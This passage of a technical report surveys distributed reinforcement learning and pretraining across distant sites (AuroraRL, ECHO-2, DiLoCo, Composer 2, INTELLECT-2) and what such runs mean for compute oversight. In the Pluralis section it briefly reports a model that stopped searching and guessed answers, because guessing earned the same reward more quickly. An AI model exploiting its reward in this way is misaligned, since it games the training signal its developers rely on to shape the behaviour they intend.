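Every run was stable when the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate in millionths was 1.6 or less, and every run collapsed when the product was 3.2 or more. Doubling the delay therefore roughly halves the highest safe learning rate. A developer with a slow link can compensate by making smaller updates, but the model then learns more slowly. With a refresh every 32 updates, the 3-billion-parameter model stayed stable for about 1,400 updates at a learning rate of 0.08 millionths.

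The time to collapse depended on the learning rate, not the delay, and some runs improved before they collapsed. Rising scores in a short test are therefore weak evidence that a delay is harmless. An 8-billion-parameter model from another family, Qwen, took twice as long to collapse at each learning rate.

The boundary varies with the method. Khatri and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.5 millionths and a lag of up to eight, for a product of up to about 4 millionths. The Llama models collapsed in that range, but Khatri and colleagues' 7,400-update run did not. That run used a capped importance weight, which plain GRPO lacks, though its model and data were also different.

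In *RLAX* (2025), a paper on training with Google's TPU chips, raising the maximum age of rollouts from 16 to 32 steps cut the average time per step from 75 to 45 seconds, and the reward rose faster in wall-clock time. In a separate test with a 3-billion-parameter model and only ten samples, very stale rollouts slowed learning. The paper recommends trial runs for each new workload.

Developers can also discard the stalest rollouts. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), filtering rollouts by the lag that built up both during generation and while waiting in the trainer's store improved results on maths problems and kept most of the speed of asynchronous training. The wait in the store does not depend on distance, so a developer who shortens it can allow more time for a slow link.

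### AuroraRL: small updates over long distances

Ruan and colleagues tested their system, AuroraRL, over ordinary links between cloud companies. The trainer writes each sparse update as a numbered file with a checksum. It sends the file in pieces, over several parallel connections, to one worker in each region, which passes each piece on to its neighbours as it arrives. Meanwhile, the workers keep generating with the old weights and switch to the new ones between batches. The software gives faster workers more questions and gives none to a worker more than one version behind. If a worker disappears, its questions go back into the pool after a time limit.

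In the main tests, the trainer was in the United States and the workers were in Canada, connected by a link that varied between 0.5 and 1 Gbps. The models had 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Two to six H100 chips trained them, and four to twelve older A100 chips generated the rollouts. For the 8-billion-parameter model, each transfer shrank 79-fold, from 15.6 GB to 202 MB (counting 1,024 MB to the gigabyte), and took 2.9 seconds. Five updates took 5 minutes 9 seconds, compared with 15 minutes 48 seconds when the trainer sent the full weights.

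AuroraRL's advantage grew with model size. It produced 2.4 to 3.7 times as many tokens per second as the full-weight system for the smallest model and 7.7 to 9.5 times as many for the largest. Letting the full-weight system lag by four updates helped, but the extra lag covered only about 400 of the roughly 500 seconds needed to send the 14-billion-parameter model.

Ruan and colleagues report that AuroraRL came within 1.31% to 8.91% of the speed of a single data centre with a very fast network. They calculated this baseline from the measured timings of the distributed runs, rather than running it, by replacing the time for each long-distance transfer with the time a fast local network would have needed. The 8.91% is therefore an estimate of the slowdown caused by slower transfer alone. Any time the distributed set-up lost in other ways, for example because its workers were uneven, is in both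 figures and cancels out.

Another test spread four workers over one to four regions. Moving from Canada alone to Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and Iceland reduced AuroraRL's speed by 13.7%, while the full-weight system fell to about a sixth of its original speed. This is good evidence that distance slows AuroraRL only a little, but because each of the four regions had a single rollout chip, it is weak evidence about sites with thousands of chips.

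The same experiments give some reason to keep the lag short. After 800 updates with a lag limit of one, the 4-billion-parameter model scored about 90% on the maths test MATH-500, whether the workers received sparse updates or full weights. With limits of two and four, it scored about 89%. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, it scored 73% with a limit of one, 67% with two and 63% with four. AIME has only 30 questions, so the two lower scores are equivalent to about two and three fewer correct answers than the first. Still, they are some evidence against the INTELLECT-2 team's four-step result, which was based on rewards during training and not scores on new problems.

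Developers may distribute rollouts simply to save money. By the paper's estimate, AuroraRL generated 21% more tokens per dollar than a reserved cluster for the 8-billion-parameter model and 59% more for the 14-billion-parameter model. Part of the larger saving arises because providers sell clusters in blocks of eight chips, so reserving one meant paying for more capacity than the job needed.

### ECHO-2: cheaper chips and longer delays

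ECHO-2 sends the full weights and accepts more staleness instead. Its developers, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO-2*, give a rule for how many rollout workers a developer must rent to keep the trainer busy. (Song also led the study of collapse.) The workers together must produce at least

κR ÷ (κT − B)

rollouts per second. Here R is the number of rollouts used in each update, T is the time an update takes, B is the time before new weights are running on nearly all the workers, and κ is the number of updates between one release of weights and the next. The trainer needs κR rollouts in each period of κT seconds, and the rule cautiously treats the B seconds of delivery as lost.

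Suppose an update uses 2,000 rollouts and takes 1,600 seconds, and delivering new weights to the workers takes 1,400 seconds. If the trainer releases weights after every update, the workers have 200 seconds left to generate rollouts and must produce ten per second. The required rate falls to 2.2 per second if the trainer releases weights after every second update, and to 1.8 if it does so after every third. By default, ECHO-2 sets κ, the number of updates per release, to one less than the staleness limit. Raising the limit from three to four would therefore let a developer in this example rent a fifth fewer workers. In Song and colleagues' tests, the trainer's idle time fell to nearly zero at about the number of workers the rule predicted.

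Delivery was slow because the experiments limited each worker to about 100 megabits per second. To avoid overloading the trainer's connection, the workers formed chains and each passed the weights to the next. With nine workers, delivery took 24 minutes. Without the chains, it took more than 30 minutes, and the trainer was idle for over two minutes between steps. A 202 MB sparse update like AuroraRL's would cross such a connection in 16 seconds. Song and colleagues list smaller updates as future work, so a developer could probably combine the two approaches.

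Four A100 chips trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, while RTX 5090 consumer graphics cards generated the rollouts. The comparison system used eight A100s in one data centre for both jobs. With the 8-billion-parameter model, each update took 8% to 9% longer than under synchronous training, but reaching the same AIME score cost 33% to 36% less. The saving depends heavily on rental prices, which were $3.06 an hour for an A100 and $0.35 for an RTX 5090. For both models, average scores on five maths benchmarks were within half a point of the comparison system's.

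Staleness limits of three, four and six kept the 8-billion-parameter model's results within about 5% of those from synchronous training. With a limit of eleven, training became unstable. Like the collapse experiments, these runs used standard GRPO, and a smaller learning rate or a better correction might have changed the limit at which training became unstable.

Song and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model for 100 updates. They generated rollouts on 76 consumer cards connected over a wide-area network instead of ten H100s on a fast local network, and used eight H100s for training in both cases. The reward curves matched, and the total cost was $1,826 instead of $1,914, a saving of 4.6%. For governance, the substitution matters more than the small saving, because a count of high-end data-centre chips would have included the H100s used for training but none of the cards that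 generated rollouts.

### Larger models, longer runs and agent tasks

None of the long-distance experiments used a model close in size to the leading ones. AuroraRL's largest model had 14 billion parameters and ECHO-2's had 32 billion, and both teams lacked the computing power to test larger ones. The evidence on whether larger models are harder to train this way is mixed. Jaghouar and colleagues found that their smaller models remained stable while both of their 32-billion-parameter models became increasingly unstable. Khatri and colleagues found that a large mixture-of-experts model was more robust than their 8-billion-parameter one because fewer of its answers exceeded the length limit. Overlong answers were a common warning sign of instability in their runs.

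The tests were also short. ECHO-2's largest model trained for 100 updates and AuroraRL's quality comparison lasted 800, whereas R1-Zero trained for 10,400. Some of the Llama runs collapsed only after 320 updates, so 100 successful updates don't rule out a later failure. The 7,400-update run, which used about as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero, is much more reassuring about moderate staleness, but its chips were not spread over distant sites. Leading developers have also moved well beyond that amount of compute. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models alone.

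A run lasting months would lose and replace machines many times. Ruan and colleagues tested the loss of one worker out of four. Output briefly fell from about 13,400 tokens per second to 4,700, then recovered to between 11,000 and 12,000 until a replacement arrived. The test shows that the software can survive a single failure, but not how months of changing workers, links and delays would affect a model's learning.

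Nearly all of these experiments used maths problems, with some coding. An agent that uses software tools may work on one task for hours, so its rollout becomes stale before it ends. If a rollout takes six hours and the trainer makes an update every ten minutes, the start of the rollout is 36 updates old by the end, even over an instant link. The workers could switch to new weights partway through, as Khatri and colleagues' did, but then many versions of the model would have written parts of the same rollout. The multi-turn maths tasks in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* are closer to this case, but still far from an agent working for hours at a remote site.

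## Controlled experiments with the learning step split between sites

Even when every rollout worker is at a remote site, the trainer is still in one place. In Khatri and colleagues' standard set-up, the trainer used a fifth of the chips. At that ratio, a run on 100,000 chips would need 20,000 for the trainer, as many as in the 25-megawatt cluster that Sastry and colleagues used to illustrate how visible AI computing is. Splitting the trainer is harder than moving the rollouts, because its machines normally pool their gradients at every update. A developer can let the sites train separately for a while and then merge the results, or keep pooling gradients at every update over a very fast link. Most tests of either approach have been in pretraining.

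### Training separately and merging

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is the best-known way to merge separately trained copies of a model. Each group of machines, called a learner, holds a full copy of the model. All the learners start from the same weights, and each trains on its own share of the data for a set number of steps, using an ordinary optimiser such as Adam. Each learner then subtracts its current weights from the starting weights. The learners average these differences, and a separate "outer" optimiser uses the average as a gradient to update the shared starting weights. Every learner receives the updated weights and begins the next round.

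Suppose two sites start with a weight of 0.500. After a round of separate training, the weight is 0.470 at one site and 0.490 at the other. The differences are 0.030 and 0.010, and their average, Δ, is 0.020. Subtracting Δ from 0.500 would give 0.480, the plain average of the two sites. DiLoCo also keeps a running total, m, of earlier changes, known as momentum. With typical settings, the outer update is

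m = 0.9 × previous m + Δ

new weight = old weight − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × m)

In the first round m is 0.020, so the weight falls by 0.027 to 0.473. If the average difference in the next round is only 0.010, m is 0.028 and the weight falls by another 0.025. Changes that the sites keep making in the same direction therefore build up, while changes in opposite directions cancel. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, momentum produces much better models than plain averaging.

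If the sites merge every 100 steps, they send a hundredth as much data as they would by pooling gradients at every step, but they send it all at once and wait for each other while they do. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, which proposes approximate merges instead of exact ones, describes exact merging as still bandwidth-heavy and easily disrupted by slow machines. Streaming DiLoCo, a later version of DiLoCo, spreads out the traffic by dividing the model into fragments and merging them at different times while training continues, but the learners still have to stay synchronised.

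### Decoupled DiLoCo

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, lets the learners run at their own speeds. A coordinating program called the syncer collects model fragments from the learners, performs the outer update and sends the results back. In the main experiments, the model had 24 fragments and the syncer merged one at every step, so it merged each fragment once every 24 steps. The learners kept training during each exchange, which could take up to two steps.

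The syncer needs only one learner to report before it can merge a fragment. If there is time to spare, it waits briefly for others. It then weights each contribution by

tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

Suppose one learner has taken 24 steps of a million tokens each since the last merge. A learner that has taken 12 steps of the same size counts half as much. A learner that has taken 24 steps but lost half its chips, and so processed half as many tokens per step, counts a quarter as much.

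The brief wait mattered when Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model with eight learners on two generations of its TPU chips, which ran at different speeds. When the syncer waited for every learner, the model averaged 54.4% on text benchmarks and 37.6% on vision benchmarks, but the chips did useful work only 84% of the time. With no wait, the chips were always busy, but the scores fell to 51.4% and 25.7%. With the brief wait, the chips were still always busy, and the scores were 55.3% and 37.0%.

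The design also works when learners join and leave during training. In one simulation, Google started with four learners and repeatedly added twelve more for limited periods, as if borrowing chips overnight. Training took 38% less time for the same total computing, with similar scores. A regulator looking for a fixed set of sites working together for months could miss such a run.

### Tests over long distances

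To test training over real distances, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners: three in the western United States, two in the Great Plains, two in the South and one in the Midwest. Douillard (2026) reports in Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, that the links ran at 2 to 5 Gbps, which existing internet connections between data centres can roughly provide. A fragment of such a model averages about 1 GB in BF16 and takes 1.6 to 4 seconds to send at those speeds, or up to twice that when several sites have to combine their versions.

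The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data centre. Standard training across the same sites was more than ten to twenty times slower. The paper calls the comparison with standard training somewhat contrived, because a company planning such training across regions would have arranged much faster links. The similar speed of the two Decoupled DiLoCo runs is better evidence that distance need not slow this kind of training, at least for a model of this size.

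The evidence on model quality comes from smaller models. A 9-billion-parameter model trained using Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners averaged 68.0% on text benchmarks and 55.3% on vision benchmarks, compared with 67.8% and 56.2% for standard training.

Larger models need faster links. The table gives Google's simulated estimates of the bandwidth needed to keep the chips computing 90% of the time while training a 5-billion-parameter model across eight data centres.

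| Method | 1-second steps | 5-second steps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 183 Gbps | 37 Gbps |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 3.0 Gbps | 0.59 Gbps |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, differences sent in 4 bits | 0.75 Gbps | 0.15 Gbps |

In a test on a 2-billion-parameter model, sending the differences in 4 bits instead of 16 raised prediction error by only 0.09%. Sending them in 2 bits raised it by 32%, so there is little room for further compression of this simple kind. Traffic grows in proportion to model size, so a trillion-parameter model with 5-second steps would need about 120 Gbps, or 30 Gbps with 4-bit differences. Splitting the trainer of a very large model this way therefore still takes a substantial connection in pretraining. By comparison, sparse updates to rollout workers for a model of similar size averaged only about 0.4 Gbps when sent every ten minutes.

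### The cost of more learners

A developer trying to keep every site small would want many learners, but merging becomes less efficient as their number grows. Google found that the learners' changes to the model are almost perpendicular to each other, so their average is much shorter than the individual changes. If one learner moves two weights by (3, 0) and another moves them by (0, 3), the average is (1.5, 1.5), which has a length of about 2.1 instead of 3. When perpendicular changes have equal length, averaging divides that length by the square root of the number of learners, so with sixteen learners it falls to a quarter.

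Google's remedy is to average the lengths and directions separately, which in this example gives (2.1, 2.1), with a length of 3. It helped most with sixteen learners, where applying it to everything except the model's token table raised a 2-billion-parameter model's average text score from 52.7% to 54.5% and its vision score from 28.2% to 33.6%. The next table shows the same model's results with different numbers of learners after this correction. The last column is the share of time spent on useful work in a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year.

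| Learners | Text score | Vision score | Useful time despite failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.1% | 36.8% | 70% |
| 4 | 55.9% | 36.8% | 82% |
| 8 | 54.4% | 37.6% | 88% |
| 16 | 54.5% | 33.6% | 93% |

More learners make a run more resilient because each failure stops a smaller part of it. The vision score was lower with sixteen learners, but Google expects larger models and longer training to narrow the gap. Some evidence supports this. With eight learners, a 2-billion-parameter model scored slightly below standard training on text after 26 billion tokens (54.4% against 55.1%) and slightly above it after 1.3 trillion (64.9% against 64.5%). Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, fitted formulas to smaller DiLoCo runs and predicted that in many settings DiLoCo would do better than standard training on the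 same amount of data. Larger runs confirmed this, with less than a hundredth of the communication. Splitting a run therefore loses some efficiency, but with a handful of learners the loss seems too small to deter a developer who has a reason to do it.

Memory sets a fairly low minimum size for each site. A learner has to store the weights and the two running averages that Adam keeps for each weight. In FP32 these take 12 bytes per weight, or 12 TB for a trillion-parameter model, which would fill the memory of 150 H100s. A working site would need more chips to hold intermediate results and finish each step in a reasonable time, but a developer wouldn't need tens of thousands of chips at each site for memory alone.

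### Pooling gradients over a fast link

NVIDIA tested the other approach, in which the sites pool their gradients at every update. *Turbocharge LLM Training Across Long-Haul Data Center Networks* describes training the company's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model on 3,072 chips, first all in Chicago and then with half of them in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel there and back. The split system ran at over 96% of the single site's speed.

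NVIDIA's software reduced the traffic by adding up the gradients in stages. The chips in each data centre first combined their gradients, so that each chip held the local total for one part of the model. Chips holding the same part then exchanged totals between the two cities and shared the results with the other chips in their data centre. The long-distance link therefore carried one combined gradient per site instead of one from every copy of the model. The software also sent the gradients in pieces, so much of the transfer happened while the chips were still computing.

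Because the sites make the same updates as a single cluster would, this method avoids the loss of efficiency that comes with merging, but it needs much more bandwidth. At two bytes per weight, a gradient for 340 billion weights is 680 GB, which would take nine minutes to send at 10 Gbps. NVIDIA's test is strong evidence that distance is manageable, but it shows little about how inconspicuous the connection could be, because NVIDIA doesn't give the speed of its link.

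Some new connections make even very large exchanges practical. Internet2's *Building Hyperscale Infrastructure for AI Research* describes a dedicated link of 57.6 terabits per second between two data centres 300 kilometres apart, which could carry NVIDIA's 680 GB in about a tenth of a second. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment for connecting AI clusters in different regions. The hypothetical 72-trillion-parameter model in Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt run would produce 144 TB of gradients in BF16, which would take 20 seconds to cross even Internet2's link. Pooling gradients at that scale requires conspicuous fibre that a regulator could look for.

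### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Google's and NVIDIA's tests concern pretraining, but Google also put three of its 5-billion-parameter models through the same later stage of training, known as post-training, to see whether Decoupled DiLoCo had left them harder to improve. On school maths problems, the two models pretrained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored 35.4% and 28.7%, compared with 23.8% for the conventionally pretrained one. On a test of general knowledge, they scored about three points lower than the conventional model. These results suggest that the method doesn't spoil a model for post-training, but they are not evidence that a developer could split post-training itself between sites.

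NVIDIA's approach should carry over most directly, since a reinforcement-learning trainer also pools gradients, and pooling them over a longer link doesn't change the updates. Updates in reinforcement learning can also be much further apart. Gradients for a 671-billion-parameter model take 107 seconds to cross a 100 Gbps link, which would be impractical if the trainer made an update every five seconds but would add at most 18% to the time if it made one every ten minutes. The added time depends on the schedule, however. R1-Zero's trainer made sixteen updates from each round of rollouts, so the transfers would have added almost half an hour to every round.

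With DiLoCo, each site could have its own trainer and rollout workers. All attempts at a question would stay at one site, so GRPO could compare them without traffic between sites. Only the data for merges would cross the link. If the trainers made an update every ten minutes and merged the whole 671-billion-parameter model once every 24 updates, two sites would each send an average of about 0.75 Gbps, or 0.19 Gbps with 4-bit differences. Each site would look like a complete, smaller reinforcement-learning project.

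The small learning rates used in reinforcement learning should make merging easier, because they limit how far the sites' weights can diverge. Miahi and Belilovsky's bound implies that 24 steps at a learning rate of one millionth can move a weight by at most 0.000034. The limit is a hundred times higher at a typical pretraining rate.

But in reinforcement learning, unlike in pretraining, the model generates its own training data, which complicates merging. After a merge, the rollouts in progress at each site all become stale at once, because the previous model generated them. Merging one fragment of the model at a time would make the change more gradual. Momentum could make the change larger by moving the weights further than either site had moved them. GRPO's clipping wouldn't prevent this, because it limits what the trainer learns from each token and doesn't apply to the outer update. Some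 of the runs that Song and colleagues studied improved for many updates before they collapsed, so a convincing test would have to continue through many merges. It would also have to compare the final model with one from a single trainer.

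## Reports of real training runs across regions and over the internet

The controlled experiments used small models and short runs. Developers have also spread the work across sites for models they meant to release, the largest of which was more than seventy times the size of AuroraRL's largest. Their accounts show that a particular arrangement worked at a particular model size. They are much weaker evidence of how much the arrangement reduced speed or quality, because none of these developers reports a matching run at a single site.

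### Composer 2

The strongest case is Composer 2, a coding model released in March 2026 by Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot had published. Cursor trained it further on code, then used reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions.

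The job ran on AI chips in three regions and on ordinary processors in four. The ordinary processors ran the environments, which are the virtual computers where the model edits files, runs programs and uses a browser during a rollout. Cursor doesn't say whether the two sets of regions overlap, so the job used between four and seven regions in total.

Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for the model, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which operated the rollout workers, described the run in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Dzhulgakov said one session might take 50 turns, with the model calling tools and reading the results. If every turn added a 0.1-second round trip to a distant environment, this would add five seconds to a session that lasts five to ten minutes or longer. Environments can therefore be a long way from the AI chips without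 slowing sessions much.

The trainer produced new weights every five to fifteen minutes. It uploaded each version as a sparse update to a shared folder on Amazon's S3 cloud storage service. Rollout clusters in the United States and Europe downloaded the updates from there, so they didn't need a direct connection to the trainer. Dzhulgakov said delivery usually took less than a minute, and at worst a few minutes. The workers then paused for perhaps 30 seconds to load the new weights, which they could do in the middle of a rollout.

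This arrangement has no private link between data centres for an investigator to find. The traffic passes through a commercial storage service, so evidence that the clusters were working together would be in the records of the storage account and the companies that supplied the chips.

Reported update sizes differ. Cursor's report gives "a handful of gigabytes". Dzhulgakov said an update might be 20 times smaller than the one-terabyte model, or about 50 GB, and Fireworks AI's published example averaged 20.3 GiB. The lowest figure is plausible if the rollout workers stored the weights in a low-precision number format. One terabyte for 1.04 trillion weights is about one byte per weight, half as much as BF16. Hu and colleagues found that only 0.07% of a smaller model's weights changed at each update in an 8-bit format. If the same share of Composer 2's weights changed, the update would take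 up around 2 GB. The disagreement matters little for feasibility, since even 50 GB every five minutes averages only 1.3 Gbps.

Cursor ran the backward pass, which computes the gradients, only on the training cluster, and does not report sending gradients between regions. Cassano said that one cluster did all of the training and that Cursor couldn't spread this part around the world. Composer 2 is therefore evidence about moving rollouts, but not about splitting the trainer, which Google and NVIDIA tested.

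Some later accounts make stronger claims than Cursor's report. Ruan and colleagues write that the job spanned several regions because no single region could host it, and they call decentralised reinforcement learning a structural requirement at that scale. In their introduction, they claim only that such a job can exceed what one region supplies. In a customer story, Fireworks AI contrasts the run with centralising training in one massive cluster, although the trainer was in one cluster. Cursor's own reasons are that separate services can grow independently and that one can keep running when another fails. The training job survived partial and complete outages of the environments and rollout workers. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, a short summary for Cursor, mentions only a pipeline "spanning multiple regions".

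Cassano explained in the interview that very large clusters are hard to find on the market. He said Cursor had tens of thousands of GPUs, whereas the big laboratories had millions. Dzhulgakov added that a cluster twice as large as the one they used would have been significantly harder to find. So Cursor couldn't easily rent enough capacity in one place, but a larger company might already have had it.

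When few people were using Composer 1.5, the previous model, Cursor also used some of the chips serving that model to generate rollouts. An official who classified those chips as serving customers would have been right for only part of the day.

The resulting model was close to the best of its time. On CursorBench, a test that Cursor built from its engineers' own coding sessions, Composer 2 scored 61.3%, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, 58.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On the public Terminal-Bench, it scored 61.7%, up from Kimi K2.5's 47.3%. Part of the improvement came from the extra training on code before reinforcement learning, so the scores don't measure how well the distributed phase worked. But the model improved steadily in Cursor's tests throughout reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that a trillion-parameter model can learn from remote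 rollouts, which AuroraRL and ECHO-2 were too small to show.

A session of five to ten minutes spans only one or two weight updates. Cursor reduced the resulting mismatch by switching to new weights mid-rollout and having the workers send back routing records. Composer 2's results provide little evidence about whether these measures would be enough for agents that work for hours.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes a successor built on the same Kimi model with 25 times as many synthetic tasks, but doesn't say whether Cursor again spread rollouts across regions. The company had by then announced that it was "bottlenecked by compute" and would use xAI's Colossus infrastructure. The Composer 2.5 post also describes a much larger model that Cursor and xAI were training from scratch, with ten times as much computing, on Colossus 2 and its million H100-equivalents. SpaceX,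 which now owns xAI, has since bought Cursor for $60 billion, according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*. Cursor turned to one very large pool of chips as soon as it could get access to one, which suggests that it had spread its rollouts across regions because it had to.

### INTELLECT-2 and untrusted machines

Whereas Cursor knew who was running its rollout workers, Prime Intellect did not have to for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model it released in May 2025. Outsiders could join the training run with their own hardware, from consumer graphics cards to full servers of H100s. Jaghouar and colleagues started from QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, and trained it on 285,000 maths and coding problems in two main experiments over about two weeks.

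Prime Intellect had no method for sending sparse updates at the time, so each new version of the weights was a 62 GB file. The trainer sent it in pieces to a set of relay servers, and workers could start downloading the first pieces before the last ones had arrived. A broadcast took 14 minutes on average to reach all the workers, a rate of about 590 megabits per second. In the experiment with shorter answers, the trainer had enough checked rollouts for its next batch about 22 minutes after a broadcast ended, and a round of training took about as long. Because the trainer accepted rollouts generated with weights two rounds old, broadcasting and generation overlapped with training, and the trainer's chips were seldom idle.

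Newer methods, which send only the weights that have changed, would make the broadcast much shorter. Miahi and Belilovsky found that fewer than 2% of the weights in their models had changed after eight updates, the number in each INTELLECT-2 round. If 2% of INTELLECT-2's weights changed, at 3.2 bytes per changed weight, the broadcast would be about 2 GB and would take around half a minute at the same speed.

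The system rewarded valid rollouts, which gave outside contributors a reason to cheat. They could save money by running a smaller model, or a compressed copy of the right one, and submitting its output as the correct model's. To detect this, Prime Intellect used TOPLOC, which checks the numbers in a model's final layer just before it picks a token. While generating text, the worker condenses these numbers into a short fingerprint every 32 tokens and submits the fingerprints with the text. A trusted machine then runs the correct model over the finished text and compares the results with the fingerprints.

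The check can be up to 100 times faster than the original generation because the validator processes all the tokens at once, as in prefill, instead of one at a time. TOPLOC's fingerprints tolerate the slight differences in arithmetic between chips running the same model, but not the larger differences that a different or compressed model produces. An ordinary digital fingerprint would be useless here because it changes completely if a single digit does. Making TOPLOC's fingerprints slowed the workers by about 1%. The validators checked only a random sample of the work, and contributors couldn't know which submissions would be checked.

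Other tests covered ways around the fingerprint:

- A contributor might write the text with a small model and run the large one over it afterwards to get valid fingerprints. Under the large model, many of the tokens would then have suspiciously low probabilities.
- Stopping an answer early would save work, so the validators required either an answer of the maximum length or an end marker to which the model gave a probability above 0.1.
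- To stop contributors from picking easy questions, the software chose each worker's questions with a formula based on its address, the training step and its number of earlier submissions.

The system rejected files that failed and expelled the machines that had sent them, which also lost part of their stake or reward.

With TOPLOC, a developer can draw on a larger pool of machines, including those whose owners nobody has vetted. Its checks show that a worker ran the right model, but not where the worker was or who owned it. However, Prime Intellect operated the run's trainer, validators and relay servers, and hosted the program that assigned the work. A regulator could therefore have questioned or stopped the project through that one company, even though the rollouts came from many contributors.

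The workers, which were outside the company's own cluster, did about 4.5 times as much computing as the trainer, or roughly 82% of the total. This is the clearest published measurement of how far reinforcement learning can shift computing to outside machines.

INTELLECT-2 improved only modestly on QwQ-32B, which had already been through reinforcement learning and so had less left to gain. Jaghouar and colleagues suspect that this earlier training also made QwQ-32B less stable. They had hoped to teach INTELLECT-2 to think for a requested number of tokens, but the runs ended before it could do so precisely. INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that the training system worked on strangers' hardware, but it does little to show that volunteers could turn a basic model into a leading one.

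### Fourteen Macs and one data-centre chip

The 14-Mac run that Miahi described for Pluralis in July 2026 used even more ordinary hardware. Seven of the Macs were in Zurich, four in Dublin, two in Paris and one in Toronto. A single Nvidia B200 trained the 8.3-billion-parameter model. One of the Macs was Miahi's laptop, which he kept using for other work during the run. It handled eight rollouts at a time, compared with 64 on the faster machines.

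The model had to answer biomedical questions, and could search 16 million research paper abstracts first. On questions it hadn't seen in training, its accuracy on the first try rose from 29% to 63%. The share of questions it got right at least once in eight tries rose from 60% to 83%. These gains are much larger than INTELLECT-2's, but they came on one narrow task that the model was bad at to begin with.

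As with Composer 2, all the traffic went through a storage bucket, in this case Cloudflare's, so no Mac had to accept an incoming connection, which home routers usually block. A new Mac could download the current weights and start generating in 124 seconds. On three steps out of four, the trainer waited about 1.8 seconds for data. Every fourth step had a longer pause, mostly to export the new weights.

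Miahi had to change the training method because the Macs and the trainer used different software and number formats, so they computed different probabilities for the same token. GRPO's clip depends on the ratio between these probabilities, which exaggerates small differences for rare tokens. If a Mac gives a token a probability of 0.0001 and the trainer gives it 0.0015, the ratio is 15, although the difference is only 0.0014. Miahi's trainer used the difference instead, and excluded a token if the two probabilities differed by more than 0.2 and learning from it would have pushed them further apart. In a test before training, the probabilities differed by that much for only 0.08% of tokens, while 6.5% of tokens fell outside the clip's range.

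The main failure, which was unrelated to distance, came in an early attempt when the model stopped searching and answered from memory, because a correct answer earned the same reward either way and guessing was quicker. Miahi fixed this mainly by ensuring that three-quarters of the training questions required a search. He concludes that the lack of fast links had no notable effect. That is plausible given how little the trainer waited, but he did not train a second model in a data centre for comparison.

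Pluralis argues that this approach could use idle consumer machines, which it estimates include about 3 gigawatts of Nvidia chips and 5 gigawatts of Apple chips, comparable to the largest AI data centres under construction. The estimate does not account for how many owners would lend their machines. Each Mac also has to hold the whole model. At one byte per weight, a model the size of Composer 2 would need a terabyte of memory on every worker, far more than a personal computer has.

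The trainer would also have to grow. In this run, 13 or 14 Macs were enough to keep one B200 busy. At the same ratio, training on the rollouts from 100,000 Macs would take around 7,000 B200s, and Pluralis's software requires the trainer to be in a single cluster. A volunteer project large enough to matter would therefore still need a sizeable data centre for the trainer, unless its developers found a way to split the trainer across sites.

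### INTELLECT-3's return to one cluster

In late 2025, Prime Intellect trained its next large model, the 106-billion-parameter INTELLECT-3, in one cluster rather than across sites. The cluster had 512 Nvidia H200 chips and fast internal links. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-3* that the whole project, including preliminary experiments, took two months. The model scored 90.8% on the AIME 2024 maths competition and outperformed some open models several times its size.

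A company founded on decentralised training chose a single cluster for its most ambitious model, which is real evidence against the method. But slow links alone can't explain the choice. Each reinforcement learning step took the trainer about 1,500 seconds, so sending a full 212 GB copy of the model in BF16 to another site at every step would have required an average of 1.1 Gbps, even without sparse updates. The run also tolerated delay, since the software kept rollouts with parts written by as many as eight versions of the model. Senghaas and colleagues note that the same software could direct rollout workers in several clusters.

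They don't explain why they kept everything together, but their account contains some likely reasons. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on worked examples, and all 512 chips pooled gradients, which did require fast links. Once the company had that cluster, moving the rollouts elsewhere might have added work for little benefit. The model was also too big for most volunteers to run, since its weights alone would fill seven consumer graphics cards with 32 GB of memory each.

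INTELLECT-3 is therefore decent evidence that a developer with access to enough chips in one place will prefer to use them there. It is much weaker evidence about a developer who can't get enough chips in one place, as Cursor couldn't, or who has a reason to keep each site small.

### How much of the work can move

The runs also provide different answers to how large a share of the chips a developer could place away from the trainer.

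| Run | Where the rollouts took place | Trainer | Rollouts' share of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Clusters in the US and Europe | One cluster | Not published |
| INTELLECT-2 | Contributors' own machines | One cluster | About 82% of computing |
| Pluralis | 14 Macs in four countries | One B200 | Not published |
| INTELLECT-3 | 352 chips beside the trainer | 128 chips | 73% of chips |

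Cassano disputes that rollouts naturally need more computing than training. Training on a token, including the backward pass, takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. If the trainer and the rollout workers both used their chips perfectly, a developer would need one rollout chip for every three in the trainer, and only a quarter of the work could move to other sites. Cassano attributes the much higher rollout shares in other runs to inefficient open-source software.

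Cassano's arithmetic assumes that the trainer learns from every rollout exactly once, but many systems discard some rollouts. Jaghouar and colleagues, for example, kept generating until they had a full batch of questions on which some attempts had succeeded and others had failed. They welcomed the extra generation because it gave outside contributors more to do. If a developer discarded half of its rollouts, the share in Cassano's ideal case would rise from 25% to 40%.

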